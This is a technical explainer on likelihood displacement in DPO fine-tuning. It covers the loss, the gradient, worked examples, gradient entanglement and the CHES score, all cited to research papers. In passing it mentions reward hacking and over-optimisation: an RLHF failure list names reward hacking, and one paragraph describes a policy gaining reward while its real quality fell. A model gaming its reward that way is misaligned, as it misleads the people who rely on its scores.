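# Likelihood displacement in direct preference optimisation and anchored objectives designed to limit it

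## Preference pairs, the reference policy and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives the two responses, but often both probabilities fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall in the better response's probability "likelihood displacement". This is sometimes harmless, but in other cases the lost probability goes to much worse responses. Researchers have since proposed loss functions that tie each response to a fixed reference to control which way its probability moves. Whether this control produces better models is an empirical question.

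### The probability of a whole response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and π is the model. The literature calls the model a policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is usually tiny. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.8, the response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the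 product into a sum, and the same response has a log probability of about −44.6. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if two responses lose probability overall, other responses must gain the same amount.

Training an assistant usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log probability of each response token. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect a model's training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main components of current recipes. SFT trains on one response at a time and uses no examples of worse answers.

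### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻. A human or another model judges which response is better. The label records only this ordering, so both responses may be good or both may be bad.

The responses in a preference pair can be on-policy or off-policy. On-policy responses come from the model being trained or, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines them, from a recent checkpoint of it. Off-policy responses come from another source, such as a public dataset. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of pair for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the same 32,000 prompts. For the on-policy set, the model answered each prompt twice and GPT-4-turbo picked the better answer. For the off-policy set, they took other models' answers from an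 existing dataset. When DPO began, Llama gave its own answers a high likelihood and the other models' answers a low one.

On-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained, tends to work better than off-policy data. *CroCo* (2026) tested this in a controlled comparison on EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model. Trained on its own responses, the model came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from a different model and everything else was unchanged, scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often stayed flat or fell slightly. The drawback of on-policy data is that fresh responses need fresh judgements. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a common compromise, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with off-policy sets.

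Off-policy pairs are still widely used. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, relies on "delta learning", the idea that the quality gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 data included 125,000 such pairs. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the dispreferred ones.

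### Why DPO displaced the reward model

Before DPO, the usual way to train on preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a second network, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher numbers than dispreferred ones. The language model then wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model rated them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model to earn higher ratings. The full objective has a second part:

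$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here r is the reward, and the reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from that copy, and the constant β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards text that the reward model overrates.

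This procedure is computationally demanding because the model must generate text throughout training while several networks occupy memory. It is also easy to get wrong. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists reward hacking, mode collapse and over-optimisation among its documented failures.

Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model by algebra. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact solution:

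$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

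DPO then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving only probabilities under the language model and its reference. Developers can therefore fit the language model to the preference pairs directly, without a reward model and without generating text during training.

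The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that researchers did not find data and settings that worked until autumn 2023. DPO then spread through models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, at a time when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open. However, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that well-tuned PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to competitive programming.

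Several recent pipelines run DPO before reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model trained with 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each, followed by three reinforcement learning runs. Thomson, a large model for legal and other professional work, was trained in the same order. *Thomson* (2026) gives two reasons: off-policy pairs teach behaviours such as output format more efficiently than reinforcement learning does, and plain SFT had quickly eroded the model's general abilities. Lambert judges that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can reach higher performance.

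A falling DPO loss does not guarantee a better model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run that converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint. The developers suspected the mechanism that balances work across the model's expert sub-networks, and DPO helped once they had switched that mechanism off. This failure had a different cause from likelihood displacement, but in both cases the training loss does not reveal the problem.

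### Score, margin and loss

The part of the reward that survives the cancellation is the score of a response. Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward.

$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The subscript θ stands for the parameters that training changes. The expression in brackets is the log-ratio, which is positive if the response is more likely than under the reference policy and negative if it is less likely. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so every score starts at 0.

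The margin is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the dispreferred one, and the DPO loss for a pair is a decreasing function of it:

$$m = s(y^{+}) - s(y^{-}), \qquad L = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\big(1 + e^{-m}\big)$$

The loss is ln 2 (about 0.693) at a margin of 0 and approaches 0 as the margin grows. The trainer averages it over all the pairs in a batch.

In the loss, β multiplies the log-ratios, so the smaller β is, the further the model must move from the reference before the loss levels off. A loss of 0.154, for example, corresponds to a margin of ln 6. With β = 1, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities must grow sixfold compared with the reference. With β = 0.1, the value that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, it must grow by a factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, though spread over 200 tokens this is only a factor of about 1.09 per token.

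Values of β are comparable only between losses constructed the same way. Prignano and colleagues average the log-ratio over the tokens of a response, whereas standard DPO sums it, so their β of 5 is not comparable to a β of 0.1 in standard DPO. *Thomson* describes the same averaging, which is meant to stop response length from influencing the margin.

### The gradient

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the loss changes fastest. The chain rule gives the gradient in two steps. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin in turn depends on the parameters only through log π_θ(y⁺), which enters with the coefficient +β, and log π_θ(y⁻), which enters with −β. The reference terms are constants, so their derivatives are zero. Together:

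$$\nabla_{\theta} L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(y^{-} \mid x)\big]$$

The factor σ(−m) is one half at the start of training. It shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs with a wide margin contribute little, and it is above one half for pairs with a negative margin.

In the gradient of the loss, both log probabilities have the same weight, βσ(−m), with opposite signs. Raising log π_θ(y⁺) by a small amount therefore lowers the loss as much as lowering log π_θ(y⁻) by the same amount. (Averaging over tokens changes this slightly, because it divides each weight by the response's length.) Rafailov and colleagues read the gradient as pushing the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that this is one of three possibilities. Both responses can also become more likely,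 with the preferred one gaining more, or both can become less likely, with the dispreferred one losing more. The two log probabilities depend on the same parameters, so a step that changes one generally changes the other.

Regrouping the terms of the margin makes the role of the reference policy plain:

$$m = \beta\,\Big[\log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta}(y^{-} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\Big]$$

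The second logarithm is a single number for each pair, fixed before training begins. A reference policy that gives both responses a probability of 0.40 leads to the same loss, for any trained model, as one that gives both 0.05. Raising or lowering both of the trained model's log probabilities by the same amount also leaves the loss unchanged. Razin and colleagues treat this as a property of a family of losses, including the alternatives IPO and SLiC, that depend on the model only through the difference between the two log probabilities.

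### Two outcomes with the same loss

For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.40, the dispreferred response 0.40 and all other responses together 0.20. The table compares two models that training might produce.

| | Reference | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferred response | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability of dispreferred response | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
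| Probability of all others | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.767 |
| Score of preferred response | 0 | 0.405 | −0.693 |
| Score of dispreferred response | 0 | −1.386 | −2.485 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.792 (ln 6) | 1.792 (ln 6) |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

In both states, the preferred response is six times as likely as the dispreferred one, the loss is the same, and the weight σ(−m) is one seventh. But the preferred response's probability rose by half from its original value in state A and fell by half in state B, where more than three quarters of the total probability is now on responses that no judge compared. An anchored objective can distinguish the two states because it constrains the score of an individual response.

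DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, which penalises divergence from the reference policy, and this penalty differs between the two states. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the reference is about 0.23 in state A and 0.81 in state B. But each state is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for some reward. State A is optimal if the other responses have the same reward as the preferred one, and state B is optimal if their reward is about 2.0 more than the preferred one's. A single preference pair is no evidence against either reward, because it compares only two responses.

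In an example from Xu and colleagues, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. A model that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. PPO cannot reach that model, because its KL penalty rules out any response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the preference data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low. However, they also proved that any policy PPO reaches by exploiting a faulty reward model minimises the DPO loss too, and a reward model that overrated unseen responses could lead PPO to shift probability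 to them as well.

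## What counts as likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing a model before and after preference training. It has occurred on a dataset D if the preference loss is lower after training and the average log probability of the preferred responses is lower too:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(y^{+} \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \log \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y^{+} \mid x)$$

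Here π_init is the model before training and π_fin is the model after it. A single pair shows displacement if log π(y⁺ | x) fell during training. Training normally starts from the reference policy, and in that case a pair shows displacement exactly when its preferred response ends with a negative score. In the example above, state B meets the definition and state A does not.

The condition on the loss excludes runs in which optimisation failed. It applies to the whole dataset, so a pair can count as displaced even if its own margin shrank.

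Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite. Telling which has happened requires reading the trained model's outputs, because the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses are not enough.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses the term in this sense, but usage varies. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reserves it for a stronger effect, in which the probabilities of both responses go to zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls a fall in both probabilities "absolute drift". It uses "squeezing" when probability concentrates on outputs that were already highly likely, and "valley collapse" when responses that were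 already unlikely lose a disproportionate amount of probability.

### Three ways to widen the margin

Suppose β = 1 and the preferred and dispreferred responses both start with a log probability of −50. Training can reach a margin of 10 by moving them, respectively, to −45 and −55, to −35 and −45, or to −70 and −80. Only the last case counts as displacement, because the preferred response becomes less likely.

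Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, observed two of these outcomes under DPO. With Pythia-1.4B and the AlpacaFarm dataset, both responses became less likely. With Mistral-7B and the UltraFeedback dataset, the preferred response became more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. The researchers suggest that the larger model had enough capacity to separate the responses, and that UltraFeedback's responses differ more in meaning because the dataset often pairs a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 one. Because both the model and the data differed between the two runs, it is unclear which mattered more. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone made both responses more likely in both settings but barely widened the gap between them.

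The falls in likelihood can be very large. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages a minute. Both responses correctly answer 12 minutes, and their quality ratings are 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO lowered the log probability of the preferred response from −14.3 to −121.5, making it less likely by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶. The log probability of the dispreferred response fell further, from −43.4 to −443.2, so the gap between the two widened from 29.1 to 321.7.

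### The first reports and their explanations

Several groups reported the effect in early 2024, before it had a settled name. Razin and colleagues credit Pal and colleagues with showing in controlled settings that it can arise when the two responses differ by only a few edits. Four more papers followed in April, with different explanations.

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, differentiated the loss with respect to x₁, the preferred response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and x₂, the same ratio for the dispreferred response. The loss is x₂/x₁ times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, so once x₁ exceeds x₂, DPO lowers x₂ faster than it raises x₁. This explains why the preferred response's probability might rise slowly, but not why it would fall, because the analysis assumes that x₁ increases during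 training. The asymmetry also disappears when the loss is differentiated with respect to log-probabilities, because it is then equally sensitive to both responses. The paper contains no experiments.

Tajwar and colleagues attributed likelihood displacement to a combination of limited model capacity, large datasets and similar responses. In a small artificial problem, they varied the number of prompts while training with IPO, a relative of DPO. With few prompts, the preferred responses gained probability and the dispreferred ones lost it. With many prompts, both lost probability to responses outside the dataset.

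*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall in the preferred response's likelihood when training Llama-2-70B-chat on school mathematics problems. The paper focuses mainly on a remedy, a retention term that keeps the preferred response likely, and does not propose a cause. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fall to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

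Razin and colleagues later observed displacement when training models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token responses. Displacement therefore does not require large datasets, long responses or supervised fine-tuning, though their analysis shows that additional training pairs can make the fall in likelihood worse.

### Three different problems

Displacement is distinct from misranking. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-tuned models did this for less than 60% of pairs in common datasets. A displaced pair can still be ranked correctly, as in the printer example. A pair can also be misranked without displacement. If the preferred response rises from 0.05 to 0.10 and the dispreferred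 one falls from 0.40 to 0.30, the margin is positive, but the dispreferred response is still more probable. Some published accuracy figures would count this pair as correct because they require only a positive margin. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define "reward accuracy" this way in *DPO-Shift*.

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a model gains reward on an imperfect measure while its real quality declines. Rafailov and colleagues found signs of it when they used beam search to find high-probability summaries under a DPO model. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step. Using five beams improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, but with more beams the summaries became extremely long and won less often. Detecting over-optimisation requires an outside judge of quality, here GPT-4, whereas log probabilities are enough to detect displacement.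 Catastrophic displacement overlaps with over-optimisation because a bad response that gains probability has a positive score by construction.

A margin can also grow without limit, with or without displacement. In the three-response example from Xu and colleagues, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the trained model's probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses. The loss reaches its minimum when b = 0, whether a is 0.99 or 0.01. The margin is infinite in both cases, but only a = 0.01 is displacement, because the reference model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.5. Limiting the margin does not prevent displacement. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, and Razin and colleagues still observed displacement with it.

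### How the choice of measurement matters

Razin and colleagues use the log probability of the whole response. Dividing it by length never changes whether a single response's log probability rose or fell, but it can reverse the sign of the average change over a dataset. Suppose a 10-token response gains 5 in log probability and a 200-token response loses 20. The average change per response is −7.5, which counts as displacement. Per token, the changes are +0.5 and −0.1, which average +0.2.

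A change in the likelihood of a whole response can also come from a few of its tokens. Rafailov and colleagues used a DPO model to score each token in a summary of a post about a job offer, then altered the summary to misstate the job's salary and seniority. The scores changed at the false words and stayed about the same elsewhere.

Averaging over pairs also hides variation. If nine preferred responses gain 1 in log probability and a tenth loses 20, the average falls by 1.1 even though most responses became more likely. Yang and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of likelihoods for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. After DPO, far fewer responses had very high likelihoods, more fell in some other parts of the distribution, and the average dropped for both preferred and dispreferred responses.

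They took their measurements on test pairs, as did Tajwar and colleagues. The formal definition concerns the training pairs, which Pang and colleagues tracked. DPO acts directly on the training pairs, so a fall in likelihood on test pairs means that the effect has spread to responses the model never trained on.

The definition compares the start of training with the end. For their one-token experiments, Razin and colleagues instead report the largest drop between any two training steps, which can be larger than the overall change.

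### The argument that an average fall is normal

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the usual training procedure makes an average fall in the preferred responses unavoidable. Their argument starts from an identity about responses sampled from the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}\big)$$

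The left side is the average score of these samples. The right side follows from the definition of the KL divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Once training has changed the model, the average score must therefore be negative. This holds for any training method, including PPO. The RLHF penalty uses the KL divergence in the other direction, averaging over the trained model's responses.

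The identity alone implies nothing about preferred responses. In the earlier example with three groups of responses, the average score over reference samples is negative in both states (−0.31 in A and −1.00 in B), but the preferred response gains probability in state A. The argument also requires preferred responses to have the same distribution as samples from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues base this premise on the common practice, recommended in the original DPO paper, of creating the reference policy by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If the reference policy exactly matches the distribution of preferred responses, their average score is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), and DPO must make them less likely on average.

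Their experiment fits the argument. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. When supervised fine-tuning came first, the scores of both the preferred and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without that step, the average score showed little trend and the preferred responses' scores stayed above zero.

The premise is doubtful in practice, however. Tajwar and colleagues object that a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses may not reproduce their distribution, and that in typical pipelines both responses in a pair come from the reference policy. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) likewise state DPO's formal assumptions as the reference policy producing two responses and a human labelling one as better. Preferred responses as a group are therefore better than typical samples from the reference policy,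 because each is the better of two samples.

In that setting, the identity applies to preferred and dispreferred responses pooled together. Half the sum of their average scores equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), and the difference between their average scores is the average margin M. Solving for the preferred responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(y^{+})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}M - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}\big)$$

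Preferred responses fall on average only if the divergence term exceeds half the average margin. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer and a bad answer a probability of 0.5 each, and training with β = 1 raises the good answer to 0.8. If pairs of identical answers count as ties, the average margin M is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.22, so the average score of preferred responses is about +0.12. A fall is possible here but not inevitable. The equation is exact for fresh samples, but the averages can differ on training pairs because the model has already adapted to them. For off-policy pairs, the equation does not limit the average score of preferred responses.

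Displacement also occurs without prior fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Razin and colleagues found it in base models that had not undergone supervised fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-2-70B-chat, using pairs of the model's own solutions in which the correct one was preferred to the incorrect one. The preferred solutions became less likely when DPO started directly from the chat model, and their probability fell further when supervised fine-tuning on those solutions came first. Such fine-tuning can therefore enlarge the fall, as the KL argument predicts.

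## Why widening the margin can lower the preferred response

The probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses depend on the same model parameters, so a training step that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response can also lower that of the preferred one.

### One training step

Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred response's log probability and g_l the gradient of the dispreferred response's (w and l stand for winner and loser). Each is a vector with one entry per model parameter. Most preference losses move the parameters along a multiple of g_w minus a multiple of g_l:

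$$\Delta\theta = a\,g_w - b\,g_l$$

The weights a and b depend on the loss and include the learning rate. For a small step, the change in a log probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^{+}) \approx a\,\|g_w\|^2 - b\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^{-}) \approx a\,\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - b\,\|g_l\|^2$$

The probability of the preferred response therefore rises only if a‖g_w‖² exceeds b⟨g_w, g_l⟩. The first term is the effect of pushing the preferred response up. The second is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred response down, which also lowers the preferred response's probability when the two gradients point in similar directions.

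DPO gives both log probabilities the same weight, so a = b. The margin between them changes by a‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. A small enough DPO step on a single pair therefore widens the margin whether the preferred response becomes more or less likely.

In a model with two parameters and a = b = 1, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the step is (−1, −1). The log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the dispreferred response falls by 3, so the gap grows by 2. The table compares this with two other pairs of gradients that widen the gap by the same amount.

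| g_w | g_l | Step | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The last two rows contain the same vectors with the labels swapped, so similarity between the gradients is not enough to lower the preferred response. The inner product equals ‖g_w‖‖g_l‖ times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so with a = b the preferred response falls only if this cosine is greater than ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so g_l must be the longer vector. In the second row the cosine is 0.89 and ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖ is 0.45.

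Weighting the two gradients unequally can make the preferred response rise and the dispreferred one fall. With the gradients in the second row, the preferred response changes by a − 2b and the dispreferred one by 2a − 5b, so any ratio a/b between 2 and 2.5 has this effect. Such a range exists whenever the gradients are not parallel and have a positive inner product, but it differs from pair to pair and shifts as the model changes.

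### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) derived these formulas in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* and called the coupling "gradient entanglement". In DPO, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely only if the inner product of their gradients is smaller than both squared gradient lengths. If the inner product lies between the squared lengths, both responses become less likely when the preferred response has the shorter gradient, and more likely when it has the longer one. The preferred response cannot become less likely while the dispreferred one becomes more likely, because that would narrow the gap.

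In their experiments, the dispreferred response often had the longer gradient, which would explain why both responses often become less likely together. The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to summarise Reddit posts. Both responses became less likely with DPO, although the researchers had not first done any supervised fine-tuning of their own. Losses with a retention term have a larger *a* and the same *b*, and the preferred response became more likely with these losses.

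Part of the overlap comes from tokens that the two responses share. Yuan and colleagues analysed two responses that differ in a single token, using a simplified model in which both responses' gradients act on the same next-token scores at each position. Before the differing token, the gradients cancel and the scores don't change. The update raises the preferred response's probability at the differing token, but lowers it at later tokens if the model assigns those shared tokens a higher probability after the preferred token than after the dispreferred one.

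Shared tokens after the differing token lose probability in the preferred response because the gradient for a token is larger when its probability is lower. Suppose the model chooses between two next tokens and gives the shared one a probability of 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.7 in the dispreferred one. The preferred response pushes the shared token's score up by 0.1 and the dispreferred response pushes it down by 0.3, a net change of −0.2. The token's log probability in the preferred response then falls by about 0.04. At the differing token, the log probability rises by about 1 if the two alternatives are equally likely. More than 25 such shared tokens would therefore outweigh this gain and lower the log probability of the whole preferred response.

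To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label preferred to the wrong one. When each response was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. It became less likely when both responses continued with the word "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two responses' gradients was negative for most of the one-word run. It was positive in the other runs and grew with the length of the shared ending. The gradients for the tokens "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for some tokens that appeared in both responses were almost parallel.

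The inequality accounts for the pattern across the runs, but it predicted the wrong direction of change in those with shared endings. In those runs, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the preferred response's likelihood to rise, yet it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

### One-token responses

Razin and colleagues traced the overlap to the vectors inside the model. To predict a token, a language model first converts the prompt and the tokens so far into a vector h, called the hidden embedding. It then takes the inner product of h with the unembedding W_z, a vector stored for each token z in the vocabulary. A larger inner product gives the token a higher probability.

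The analysis treats the hidden embedding of every possible text as a free parameter that training can change directly. In a real network, embeddings are outputs of shared weights, so changing one changes others. This simplification leaves out the architecture and keeps only the geometry of the vectors. The analysis also assumes very small training steps and describes the direction of change at one moment, not over a whole run.

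For a single pair of one-token responses, the rate of change of the preferred response's log probability is proportional to

$$\langle W_{+} - \bar{W},\; W_{+} - W_{-}\rangle + \big(1 - \pi(y^{+}) + \pi(y^{-})\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

Here W₊ and W₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens, and W̄ is the average unembedding over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The second term is the effect of changing the unembeddings, and it is never negative. The first is the effect of moving the hidden embedding, which DPO pushes in the direction W₊ − W₋. This term can be negative, and two things make it more so:

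- The preferred and dispreferred unembeddings point in similar directions.
- Other tokens that the model considers likely have unembeddings aligned with W₊ − W₋. These tokens gain probability at the preferred token's expense.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. The preferred token has the unembedding (2, 0), the dispreferred one (4, 2) and the third (−2, 0). If h is about (0.17, −1.07), their probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Training moves h in the direction (−2, −2), which contributes −1.6 to the rate of change of the preferred token's log probability. The change in the unembeddings contributes only +0.6, so the preferred token's log probability falls at a rate of about 1.0. The dispreferred token's log probability falls much faster, at a rate of 11.4, and the third token's rises.

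If training cannot move the hidden embedding, only the second term remains, and the preferred token's probability never falls. Yuan and colleagues reached a similar result for a model with frozen embeddings. Ren and Sutherland conjectured that displacement is caused by a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a dispreferred response moves probability to outputs that were already likely. They analysed one-token responses with a fixed embedding, but Razin and colleagues proved that in this setting the upward push on the preferred token always compensates for squeezing. Squeezing may still influence where probability goes, but it does not fully explain why the preferred response loses probability.

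The frozen-embedding result also limits what the GPT-2 experiment shows. The probability of one-word preferred responses rose in that experiment, but Razin and colleagues saw it fall in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, even when the preferred token was "Yes" and the dispreferred one was "No".

### Longer responses and the CHES score

Responses of several tokens add a dependence on hidden embeddings. Let h⁺_k be the embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of the preferred response, and h⁻_k the equivalent for the dispreferred one. Besides the unembedding terms for the first token at which the responses differ, the rate of change now contains

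$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^{+}_{k,k'}\,\langle h^{+}_{k}, h^{+}_{k'}\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^{-}_{k,k'}\,\langle h^{+}_{k}, h^{-}_{k'}\rangle$$

The first sum compares the preferred response's embeddings with each other, and the second compares them with the dispreferred response's. Each coefficient α lies between −2 and 2 and measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A prediction error is the actual token's one-hot vector minus the model's predicted probabilities.

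These sums are the earlier condition in another form. The gradient with respect to the unembeddings is found by multiplying the prediction error at each token of a response by the hidden embedding there, then adding up the results. The first sum is therefore the part of ‖g_w‖² that comes from the unembeddings, and the second is the part of ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ that comes from them.

Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients are mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined. They set all of them to 1, which gives the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

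$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-}\rangle - \|H^{+}\|^2, \qquad H^{+} = \sum_{k} h^{+}_{k}, \quad H^{-} = \sum_{k} h^{-}_{k}$$

A higher value of the score ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖² predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. The inner product ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ is large when the model represents the two responses similarly. Subtracting ‖H⁺‖², the inner product of H⁺ with itself, measures this similarity relative to the preferred response.

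The score depends on which response is preferred. If H⁺ = (1, 0) and H⁻ = (2, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If the labels are swapped, it is 2 − 5 = −3. A symmetric measure, such as the number of edits between the two responses, would give the same value in both cases.

The score omits the unembedding terms, so it is 0 for every pair of one-token responses, even though displacement in such pairs can be severe. The model predicts both tokens from the same embedding, that of the prompt, so H⁺ = H⁻.

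### Testing the score

Calculating CHES scores requires running the model once over the dataset, without any training. Razin and colleagues calculated them for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each model and dataset, they selected five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model with DPO on each subset and measured the average change in the log probability of the subset's preferred responses.

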